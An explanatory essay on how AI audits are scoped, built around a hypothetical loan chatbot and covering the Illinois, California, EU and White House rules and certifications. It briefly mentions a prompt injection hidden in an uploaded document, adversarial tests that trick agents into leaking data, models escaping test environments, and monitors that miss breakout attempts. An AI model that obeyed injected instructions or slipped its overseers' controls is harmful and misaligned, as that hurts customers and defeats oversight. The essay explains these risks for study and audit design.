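# How auditors choose what to verify in AI systems, and what falls outside audit scope

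## What an audit is and how its scope narrows

In an audit, someone independent of the audited party examines a defined object against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The best-known kind is the yearly audit of a company's accounts, in which an outside accountant checks the accounts against a set of reporting rules and tells shareholders whether the accounts comply. Accountants have extended this process to greenhouse gas statements, internal controls and compliance with laws. Researchers, regulators and companies now apply it to AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, answer customers' questions or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

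People rely on audits when they cannot check something themselves. A bank's customer cannot read the million conversations that the bank's chatbot held last year, and the auditor will not read them all either. The auditor verifies a few properties, and the conclusion holds only for those. An audit's scope is the objects, properties, period and locations that its conclusion covers. Much of what worries people about an AI system falls outside the scope before testing begins, often for reasons that auditors would defend as good practice.

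### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) contains the international rules for audits of anything other than past accounts. Its publisher, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes standards for professional accountants. Accountants call this work an "assurance engagement" and tend to keep the word "audit" for accounts, but people in AI use "audit" for both.

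There is no separate international standard for AI systems. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists no project to write one. The nearest entry is an information-gathering exercise on other subjects, such as the digital tagging of company reports. The AI guides on the board's web page *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* cover the AI tools auditors use in their own work. An accountant auditing a chatbot under the board's rules in December 2026 therefore works from the general standard.

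Under that standard, every audit has at least three parties: the company responsible for the object being audited, the auditor who examines it, and the readers who use the result to make decisions, such as customers, investors or a regulator. The auditor cannot also be the company or a reader. The company may be one of the readers, but not the only one. It may also hire the auditor, and in many audits it produces the figures that the auditor checks.

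Suppose the object of an audit is a bank chatbot's answers about interest rates over three months. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging those answers, such as the bank's price list and a rule that at least 95% of answers must match it. The evidence is whatever the auditor uses to judge the answers, such as conversation logs. The conclusion is the auditor's written judgement on whether the answers meet the criteria.

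An auditor can measure how a bank's chatbot performs, or the bank can do the measuring, publish a statement such as "97% of our chatbot's quotes are correct", and have the auditor check it. Accountants call the second arrangement an attestation engagement. It gives the bank considerable control over the scope, because if the bank makes a claim only about interest rates, the auditor checks only that claim.

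### Evaluations, inspections, certificates and agreed procedures

The American and Canadian accountants' institutes (AICPA and CPA Canada) complained in a joint paper that people use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many different services, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. Technology consultancies and internal teams provide some of these services, and may not follow the professional standards that bind accountants.

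An evaluation is a test or measurement of an AI system, such as asking a chatbot 1,000 loan questions and counting 962 correct answers. That result can serve as evidence in an audit, but an audit also requires an independent person to compare it with a criterion and report whether the system passes. Even specialists blur this distinction. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as typically a check on compliance with predefined standards. Its leading example is a study by the journalists' organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS, a program US courts used to predict reoffending, was biased against defendants of colour. The study was independent and important, but it was closer to an evaluation because nobody had fixed in advance how large a disparity would count as a failure.

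In an inspection, an authorised person checks an item against a fixed list, and the item passes or fails. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives the example of cars, where the law requires manufacturers to let state-approved mechanics confirm that a vehicle is roadworthy. The mechanic has little choice about what to check, whereas an auditor has to plan the work.

Certification ends in a mark that the holder can display. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had one of its own AI agents (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) put through adversarial testing and certified against a standard called AIUC-1. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the standard covers security, safety, reliability, data privacy and accountability, among other concerns. Assurance and certification are now merging. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on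 AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind AIUC-1, have launched an "assurance certification". They present it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk is narrower than it may sound to an outsider, who might be more interested in the risk to the people who interact with these systems.

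Of the services that resemble an audit, the agreed-upon procedures report is the easiest to mistake for one. The client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, the accountant carries them out, and the report gives the factual findings with no conclusion. For example, the report might show that a chatbot correctly answered 194 of the 200 questions on the agreed list. Readers must decide for themselves whether 194 is good and whether those were the right questions. In an audit, the auditor chooses the procedures and may have to add more if something unexpected turns up. *AI Accuracy*, a sales page from the accounting firm Sensiba, offers an agreed-upon procedures report to companies whose customers ask how they can know that the AI "can be trusted". The firm calls the work an attestation engagement under American standards. The IAASB does not count it as assurance, and under its framework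 accountants must not use the words "assurance" or "audit" inappropriately in such a report.

### How sure the auditor claims to be

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance in audits, reasonable and limited. For reasonable assurance, the auditor works until there is an acceptably low risk of approving something materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to change a reader's decision. The auditor then states the conclusion positively, as in "In our opinion, the bank has complied, in all material respects", with the rule. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The conclusion is then worded negatively, stating that, after the work described, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the bank broke the rule.

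An auditor who had barely looked could also truthfully write the second sentence. The IAASB therefore expects a limited assurance report to describe the work more fully, so that readers can judge how thorough it was. It also requires the work to be "meaningful", or likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount. Limited assurance can still fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. The board sets no percentage for either level because it treats the risk as a matter of professional judgement that can't be measured precisely.

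Even reasonable assurance is less than certainty, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. An auditor who finds a problem can issue a qualified conclusion (the bank complied except in one respect), an adverse one (it did not comply), or a disclaimer (the evidence was insufficient to support a conclusion). An auditor who starts a reasonable assurance engagement and can't find enough evidence may not relabel it as limited assurance.

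### Suitable criteria

The same object can pass or fail an audit depending on the criteria. The IAASB gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. An auditor must therefore decide whether the criteria are suitable before accepting a job. There are five tests of suitability, illustrated here with the bank's chatbot.

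- Relevance: the result helps readers make a decision. The number of conversations per day does not help a customer decide whether to trust the advice.
- Completeness: the criteria omit nothing that could reasonably be expected to change readers' decisions. A check on interest rates that ignores fees would fail.
- Reliability: different auditors in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. "The chatbot gives helpful answers" fails, since auditors will differ over what is helpful.
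- Neutrality: the criteria do not tilt the result. A bank that picks the test questions after seeing which ones its chatbot gets right has not met this.
- Understandability: readers can follow the result. A score of 0.83 on the bank's private quality index tells them nothing.

If the criteria are unsuitable and the client cannot fix them, the auditor must not accept the work as an audit unless a law requires the auditor to proceed. In that case, the report may not claim to follow the international standards. Offering only limited assurance does not avoid this rule, because criteria that are unsuitable for one level of assurance are unsuitable for the other. These rules bind only those who claim to follow the standard, so a consultancy outside the profession can still sell an "audit" of whether a chatbot is ethical.

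Auditors presume that criteria from laws and recognised expert bodies are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) suggests that a law is too vague if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it. Management then has to write down how it has applied the law, and the auditor uses that document as criteria alongside the law. ICAEW also holds that ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, is not suitable until a company has turned it into specific control objectives. Established criteria can also change. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports a public consultation on revising the criteria that American accountants use to assess controls over information systems.

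According to Accounting Today, the AICPA and CPA Canada paper identifies the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles to AI assurance. People want AI systems to be fair and explainable, but there is no agreed frame of reference yet for judging either quality. The paper proposes that the audited company, or whoever hires the auditor, select the criteria.

The duty to decline an audit that lacks suitable criteria seems sensible. Without it, two auditors could examine the same chatbot for "fairness" and reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong. But the duty has a large side effect, which is to steer audits towards properties that people can already measure. Criteria only have to be consistent, not numerical, but if a question has no accepted measure, somebody has to invent a definition and defend it before the audit can start.

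If suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of an object, the IAASB also allows the auditor to treat that aspect as the object and audit it alone. Much of the narrowing happens this way, because the completeness test then rules out far less. For example, criteria that are far too incomplete for judging whether a chatbot is safe can be complete for judging whether it quotes the right interest rate.

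### Process, property and outcome

An auditor of an AI system may verify what the company did (process), how the system behaves (system properties), or what happened to people (outcomes). For a bank's chatbot that gives loan advice, the auditor could check whether the bank carried out a risk assessment before launch, how often the chatbot quotes a wrong rate, or whether anyone took out a ruinous loan on its advice.

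Processes meet the five tests most easily. An auditor can check whether a risk assessment dated before launch is on file, and two auditors will agree on the answer. One of ICAEW's examples of an informal criterion is the number of times a committee should meet in a year. An auditor can verify that the committee met that often, but it may still have approved a harmful product at each meeting. System properties are harder to verify because they require a test and a pass mark, and the test may not measure the property it is supposed to measure (the problem of construct validity). To verify an outcome, the auditor has to find out what happened to people after they used the chatbot and whether the chatbot caused it.

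Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, similarly divides audits into three types (Brown, 2026, *AI auditing strengthens internal controls, compliance, and trust*). Governance audits cover policies, roles and approvals; model audits cover the data and whether the model works as intended; and functionality audits cover outputs and their real-world implications. The sample questions for functionality audits, however, are mostly about the outputs themselves, such as whether they match the model's purpose and whether any are unexpected. Auditors choose which risks to address because, as Anburaj says, "No one audit is going to address every single type of risk".

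### A loan chatbot, and ten ways it could hurt someone

A hypothetical bank puts a loan-advice chatbot on its website in January 2026. The chatbot explains loans, quotes prices and suggests products, while human staff decide who gets credit. In September the bank hires an auditor to tell its customers whether the chatbot is safe to use.

Kun summarises a seven-stage model of an AI audit by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts and reviewed 435 audit tools. The auditor first identifies harms the system could cause, then chooses principles and norms. Later stages include gathering data, analysing it and communicating the results.

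1. The chatbot quotes a wrong interest rate or fee.
2. It suggests dearer loans to women than to men with the same finances.
3. It reveals one customer's account details to another.
4. It recommends loans that customers cannot repay.
5. It puts off people who would have qualified, and they never apply.
6. It explains loans less clearly in Spanish than in English.
7. It presses customers to borrow more than they came for.
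8. It responds carelessly to someone in despair over debt.
9. It obeys instructions that a fraudster hid in an uploaded document, and sends the customer to a fake payment page.
10. Customers come to depend on it and stop comparing lenders.

The auditor first drops dependence from the scope. In this example, no law, industry standard or bank policy covers it, so the auditor has nothing to compare the chatbot with.

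The bank does have a policy on pressure and despair. It tells the chatbot's developers to avoid "undue pressure" and to treat customers "with care". But two auditors could read the same conversation and disagree about both, so there is no agreed criterion and these harms also fall outside the audit's scope. The bank could bring pressure into scope by defining "undue pressure" as suggesting a larger sum than the customer asked for. An auditor could check for that, but would miss a chatbot that wears people down without naming a figure. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable", and this definition is a small example of that process.

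Everyone agrees on the criterion for Spanish, which is that explanations should be equally clear in both languages. The auditor lacks a metric, a fixed procedure for turning clarity into numbers that can be compared across the two. A panel of bilingual customers could probably provide one, but not before the report is due.

Unaffordable loans have a rule, a criterion and a metric, namely the share of borrowers in default after 24 months. They have no evidence yet, because the oldest loans are eight months old. The people whom the chatbot put off are a worse case. They left without giving their income, so nobody can tell which of them would have qualified, and waiting will not help. (In other audits the evidence exists and the company does not hand it over, which is a problem of access.)

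The auditor's sample will probably miss the fraudster's document. The auditor plans to draw 2,000 conversations at random from the logs. If the trick succeeds in one conversation in 50,000, the chance that the sample contains any case of it is about 4%. Deliberately attacking the chatbot would be a better test, but the bank and the auditor agreed only on a review of logs and some tests with scripted customers.

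Three harms survive. The auditor can compare quoted prices with the price list and search the sampled logs for other people's account details. For the difference between women and men there is an older method, which Kun describes: researchers sent pairs of testers, alike in all but one respect, to landlords and recorded how each was treated. The auditor writes 500 pairs of fictional customers and compares the loans that the chatbot suggests. If all goes well, the conclusion reads something like this:

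> In our opinion, from 1 March to 31 August 2026 the chatbot met, in all material respects, the bank's published criteria for correct prices, equal suggestions to women and men, and confidentiality of account details.

All three are system properties, so the conclusion covers no outcomes. The auditor might add a sentence on process, confirming that the bank completed a risk assessment before launch. That assessment could well list all ten harms, but the auditor would have verified that the list exists but nothing about the seven that dropped out.

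The IAASB provides a weak check on this kind of narrowing. When an audit covers only part of something larger, the auditor may need to make clear that the conclusion does not extend to the whole. It may also be appropriate to ask whether the chosen part meets readers' needs, and whether the company has left out more significant matters with worse results. The board's example is a company that seeks an audit of its environmental successes only. Customers who wanted to know whether the chatbot was safe probably care more about loans they can't repay than about a misquoted fee. An auditor who took this concern seriously would list the seven missing harms next to the opinion and explain why each was left out, but the standard leaves that to the auditor's judgement.

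## Who sets the criteria: laws, standards and company policies

The auditor of the loan chatbot used the bank's own criteria because no legislature or standards body had written any for chatbots that give loan advice. Many AI audits start with a similar lack of outside criteria. New York City's law on hiring software is unusual in specifying exactly which number the auditor must calculate. Elsewhere, legislators who want AI audits have mostly referred the auditor to another document, such as the company's safety plan or an industry standard, which then determines what the audit covers.

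### Illinois: auditing a company's safety plan

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires third-party audits of AI developers. The auditor reaches a conclusion about the company, and the Act does not require the auditor to test any models. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require such audits, though it describes them as audits of AI models.

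The duty applies to large frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bank is not one of them, though it may well rent the model behind its chatbot from one. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

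Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the framework and the audit both appear in Section 10, and the auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section". The auditor therefore has to find out whether the developer has:

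- published a framework and followed it;
- reviewed the framework at least once a year, and published any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- published a report with each new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as its intended uses and summarising the catastrophic risk assessments;
- sent the state regular summaries of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally;
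- avoided materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows the framework.

The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements and explain any "material deviations". It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The Act defines neither phrase and does not mention reasonable or limited assurance, although a statement that a developer has substantially complied resembles the positive wording of reasonable assurance. It also sets no criteria for good internal controls, so the auditor will have to supply them.

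Other duties fall outside the audit because they appear in other sections. Under Section 15, for example, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The auditor must check whether the company followed its own framework for responding to incidents, but not whether it met the 72-hour deadline. The law firm Cooley describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act, which is hard to reconcile with the words "this Section".

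The drafters may have wanted audits to cover incident reporting too. Section 17 allows developers to comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one, but only if the federal law requires audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting, with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. The current Illinois text doesn't require an audit of incident reporting, so there is no state requirement to compare with the federal one.

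### Promises as criteria

The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the use of outside evaluators and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the Illinois General Assembly set no minimum for the thresholds or the safeguards. Once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and the auditor must report whether it did.

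Suppose Developer A promises to have 20 biologists test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to delay the release if novices do twice as well with the model as without it. Developer B promises to "assess biological risks by appropriate methods". Short of time, A tests one of its five models with only 14 biologists. B asks one employee to spend an afternoon with each model. The auditor may well have to report a material deviation at A, while B gets a clean report. Anyone comparing the two reports would probably conclude that B is more careful. A's lawyers might then suggest a vaguer framework for next year to avoid another reported deviation.

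The Act provides some protection against this. If A loosens its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days, which lets journalists and rival companies criticise them, but A could release a model in the meantime. B's promise might also fail the reliability test described in the previous section, since two auditors could easily disagree about which methods are "appropriate". An accountant working under the international standard would have to get firmer criteria from B or decline the job. The exception for audits that a law compels an auditor to accept would not obviously apply, because Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but does not require any auditor to accept the work. B could then look for a less strict auditor. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it is unclear how an auditor outside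 the accounting profession will interpret that.

Still, it is hard to think of much better criteria that Illinois could have written in 2026. "Frontier models must be safe" would have given auditors no suitable criteria, and a list of specific tests would have been out of date by the first audits in 2028. The developer knows its own models and can write a framework that is both specific and current. The Illinois Act in effect makes a legal duty of ICAEW's advice that managers write down how they apply vague laws. An audit against a weak promise is also better than no audit, because outsiders have so far had little way to check whether a company kept its promises.

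The ban on misleading statements could widen the audit. If B announces, after its employee's afternoon of testing, that its model poses "minimal biological risk", the auditor has to consider whether that is misleading, and can't settle the question by reading B's framework. B could defend itself under the Act by arguing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

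The audit may matter outside Illinois too. California and New York also require frontier developers to publish frameworks, but not to have them audited. Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the laws "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second description seems closer for audits, because a developer will probably write one framework for all three states. The Illinois auditor will then be checking the document that regulators in California and New York also rely on.

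### Which harms count as catastrophic

Since the framework is a plan for catastrophic risks, the definition of that term limits the audit more than anything else in the Act. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's model must stand to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and all of this harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

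- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a lot of serious harm, as some invented cases show.

| Event that a developer foresees | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
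|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, which kills 60 people | Yes | Enough victims, and a listed type of conduct |
| The same attack kills or injures exactly 50 people | No | The Act requires more than 50 |
| A model with no human oversight carries out a cyberattack that causes $3 billion in damage | Yes | Enough damage, and a listed type of conduct |
| A criminal gang closely supervises a model through the same cyberattack | Probably not | Humans oversee the model |
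| A chatbot encourages 200 people to kill themselves, in separate conversations over a year | No | No single incident with more than 50 victims |
| An engineer relies on a model's faulty calculation, and a stadium stand collapses on 80 people | No | An honest error is not a listed type of conduct |
| A model turns down a million qualified borrowers because of their ethnicity | No | No deaths, injuries or loss of property on the required scale, and no listed type of conduct |

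The definition excludes the five cases mostly because it requires a single incident and particular types of conduct. People who object to the definition tend to notice the number 50 first, but lowering it to 10 would bring in only one of the five.

The Act also contains express exclusions. The one likely to cause the most argument covers information that anyone could already find in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer could argue that its model only repeats what is in published biology papers. An auditor might answer that 40 scattered papers are not substantially similar to a set of working instructions. The Act contains little guidance for deciding between these arguments.

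None of the loan chatbot's ten harms comes close to meeting the Act's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. Other laws deal with discrimination and faulty engineering. The narrow definition lets the few people qualified to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen spend their time on that. A developer could also promise more than the Act requires, for example by adding a chapter on users' mental health to its framework. The auditor might not have to check that chapter, since the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

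### California: rules for auditors, with most criteria to follow

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors and rules for their conduct. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit.

Both laws concern the "covered AI audit". In the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), this means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system and needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a chatbot flatters its users would qualify only if the company needed controls on flattery to comply with a California law. Even when a law applies, the auditor examines the controls around the AI system, and could conclude that a company has a sound procedure for testing its models without concluding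 anything about how the models behave.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered an earlier, broader version of the bill, in which a covered audit could verify whether the AI system itself complied with state law or assess the system against an "advanced safety standard". On 24 August, legislators removed the state's duty to develop such standards and the commission planned for that purpose. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed both changes and argued that companies could use impact assessments and risk management programs without the problems that third-party audits cause.

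An earlier version of SB 813 also gave developers a strong reason to seek outside checks. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court hearing a lawsuit over injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit against a recognised standard is relevant to such a case but does not decide it.

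By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating AI auditors, called "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show their expertise and independence, and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. Working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, will advise the agency on standards. Until those standards exist, applicants will in effect propose the audit criteria, and the agency will decide which applicants to approve.

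AB 1405 takes effect in stages, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must use widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none are available, the auditor can apparently proceed without them. Licensed accountants can satisfy much of AB 1405 by following their own profession's attestation standards, which require suitable criteria. So if a requested audit has no suitable criteria, only an accountant following those standards would have to refuse it.

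The auditor's report must give the scope, results and limitations of the audit, including any matters "within the scope" that the auditor did not assess. It would therefore have to disclose anything in scope that went unassessed because the auditor ran out of time or the company withheld documents, but not the loan chatbot's seven missing harms, which the auditor left out of the scope at the start. The auditor must give the report to the audited company, but AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. Illinois developers, by contrast, must publish a redacted copy of theirs.

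Any audits of frontier developers in 2027 are more likely to come from a promise that six companies have made to the White House than from state law, because the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028 and the California register opens in 2029. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said in an MLex article (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit", which may be right about new legislation.

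### The White House accord: auditors before standards

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company is to run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend). An internal team is to check the controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether they work, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee everyone involved.

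The accord lists some risks for the controls to cover, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but does not define how well the controls must perform to count as "working". If a company's monitoring system catches 60% of a model's attempts to break out of a test environment, one auditor could conclude that it is working because it catches most attempts, and another that it is failing because it misses 40%. The accord also has no equivalent of the Illinois threshold of 50 victims, so an auditor could look at much smaller incidents, such as a model gaining access to another company's computers. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed test incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

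*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. Each must hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to write their own minimum internal standards for the technical safety controls. An accountant could hardly judge those criteria suitable before accepting the job if the client still has a month to write them.

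It is also uncertain whether the result will be an audit or only an evaluation. An audit needs outside readers, but Mascellino's account of the accord mentions none, only an external auditor who reports to a committee of the company's own board.

Congress could eventually set the criteria by law. The proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, would establish federal oversight of frontier AI, and its full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation." If Congress passed a law with strict enough audit requirements, Illinois could designate it as a substitute, and developers could then choose the federal criteria.

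### The EU: broad criteria that companies mostly check themselves

Cooley lists the European Union's AI Act among the foreign parallels to the Illinois audit. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before putting it on the market. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, marking exams and scoring borrowers. The requirements cover risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, the quality of training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The rules set no minimum number of victims. They aim to prevent harms such as the ethnic discrimination in the table above, which Illinois auditors can ignore.

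For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, however, the provider conducts the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark found on toys and kettles. As nobody independent takes part, this is not an audit. (The EU does require independent audits of the largest online platforms, under its Digital Services Act.)

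Outside assessments are done by a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. For AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, the notified body checks the AI requirements in the same procedure.

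Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. They matter a great deal for audit criteria because the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which leaves open how to measure accuracy and what level is appropriate. The experts who write the standards, many of whom work for technology companies, will decide much of this.

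EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. If the bank with the loan chatbot were in Europe, the rules probably wouldn't cover its chatbot, because it explains loans while staff judge the applicants. If the chatbot began to score applicants' creditworthiness, it would become a high-risk system, but its provider could still assess it without an outside assessor.

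### Certificates: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1

Companies can seek outside certification before any law requires it. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which a company runs its AI work. The company has to assess its risks, consider how its AI affects people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier then decides whether the management system conforms to the standard, and usually returns each year for a smaller check and every three years for a full one.

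The certifier does not conclude that any AI system behaves well. The bank could obtain the certificate with a chatbot that misquotes one interest rate in ten, if the bank had assessed the risk, assigned someone to deal with it and followed its procedure for corrections. The certifier would check the records of those steps and would not need to test the chatbot. The bank also sets many of its own objectives and decides which parts of its business the certificate covers. ICAEW's objection that ISO/IEC 27001 is too general to serve as audit criteria by itself seems to apply here too.

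SOC 2 is an American report on a company's controls over its information systems. The auditor, who must be an accountant, gives an opinion on whether the controls meet criteria from the AICPA. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In the more demanding version, called Type 2, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. For the loan chatbot, the auditor might verify that only approved staff can change its instructions, and that the bank removes their access when they leave. These checks would not stop an approved employee from writing instructions that lead the chatbot to press customers into larger loans.

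AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents under which KPMG obtained a certificate, is meant to cover some of what SOC 2 doesn't cover. Testers try to make the agent misbehave, for instance by tricking it into revealing another customer's account details, and repeat the tests at least every quarter. For a chatbot, this is a considerable improvement on an annual audit, because the bank's supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. A trick that failed in March may work in June even though every control in the SOC 2 report has stayed the same.

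A company that holds both a SOC 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate has had an outsider check its controls and some of its AI's behaviour. Such testing can find attacks like the fraudster's hidden instructions, which the loan chatbot's auditor would probably have missed in a random sample of conversations. Unaffordable loans are harder to find, because a tester would need to know the customer's finances and somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as unaffordable.

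## Ranking what to check: materiality and risk in financial audit

An auditor who has criteria to judge the object against still has to decide where to look. A bank's accounts summarise millions of payments, and the audit team has a few months and a limited budget. Accountants have worked on this problem for much longer than AI auditors have. They decide how large an error must be to matter, work out where an error of that size is most likely, and spend most of their hours there.

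### How large an error has to be

Suppose the bank with the loan chatbot expects a pre-tax profit of $200 million. By a common rule of thumb, errors start to matter at about 5% of that profit, so the auditor sets materiality at $10 million. HKICPA's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009), the Hong Kong edition of the international standard, says that 5% of profit might suit a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses might suit a not-for-profit body. The choice is a matter of professional judgement, and if the bank's profit varies a lot from year to year, the auditor may start from revenue instead.

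The percentage is a shortcut for judging whether an error or omission could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. HKICPA tells auditors to think of those people as a group and to assume they know something about business and read the accounts with reasonable care. The auditor does not consider how an error might affect one reader with unusual needs.

Small errors can add up to a material one. Tests that reliably catch errors of $10 million could miss three errors of $4 million each. The auditor therefore plans the tests around a lower figure, perhaps $6 million, called performance materiality. The auditor may also set a much lower limit for items that readers care about regardless of size, such as directors' pay or deals between the company and its managers' relatives.

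Some American companies came to treat errors below 5% as automatically immaterial. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, objected in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They described a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%, and whose managers and auditor had concluded that nothing was material because no item was misstated by more than 5%. The staff accepted the percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast, helps managers earn a bonus or conceals an illegal transaction. At the bank, a $1 million error is 0.5% of profit, but it could be material if it earned the chief executive a bonus.

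### Where the errors are likely to be

The auditor then splits each important item in the accounts into separate claims, which accountants call assertions. For example, the single line "Loans to customers: $8 billion" can be wrong in several ways.

| Assertion | What the bank claims about its loans | One way to test it | Possible risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The borrowers are real and owe the money | Pick loans from the books and write to the borrowers | Medium |
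| Completeness | The books include every loan | Pick payments to borrowers and look for the loans in the books | Low |
| Rights | The bank still owns the loans | Read the contracts for any loans it has sold | Low |
| Valuation | The $8 billion allows for borrowers who won't repay | Rework the bank's estimate of its losses | High |
| Presentation | The notes to the accounts describe the loans properly | Compare the notes with the reporting rules | Medium |

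Existence and completeness need tests that run in opposite directions. An auditor who starts from the books can confirm every loan in them and never learn about a loan the bank left out. Valuation is the hardest to check at a bank because it depends on what thousands of borrowers will do, so the auditor will probably spend the most time on it.

### The audit risk model

Accounting students learn a formula for deciding how much testing each assertion needs:

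audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, defines the other three risks (inherent, control and detection risk) in its standard *AS 1101*.

- Inherent risk is how prone an assertion is to material error, before considering any of the company's own checks.
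- Control risk is the risk that those checks fail to prevent the error or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's tests miss it too.

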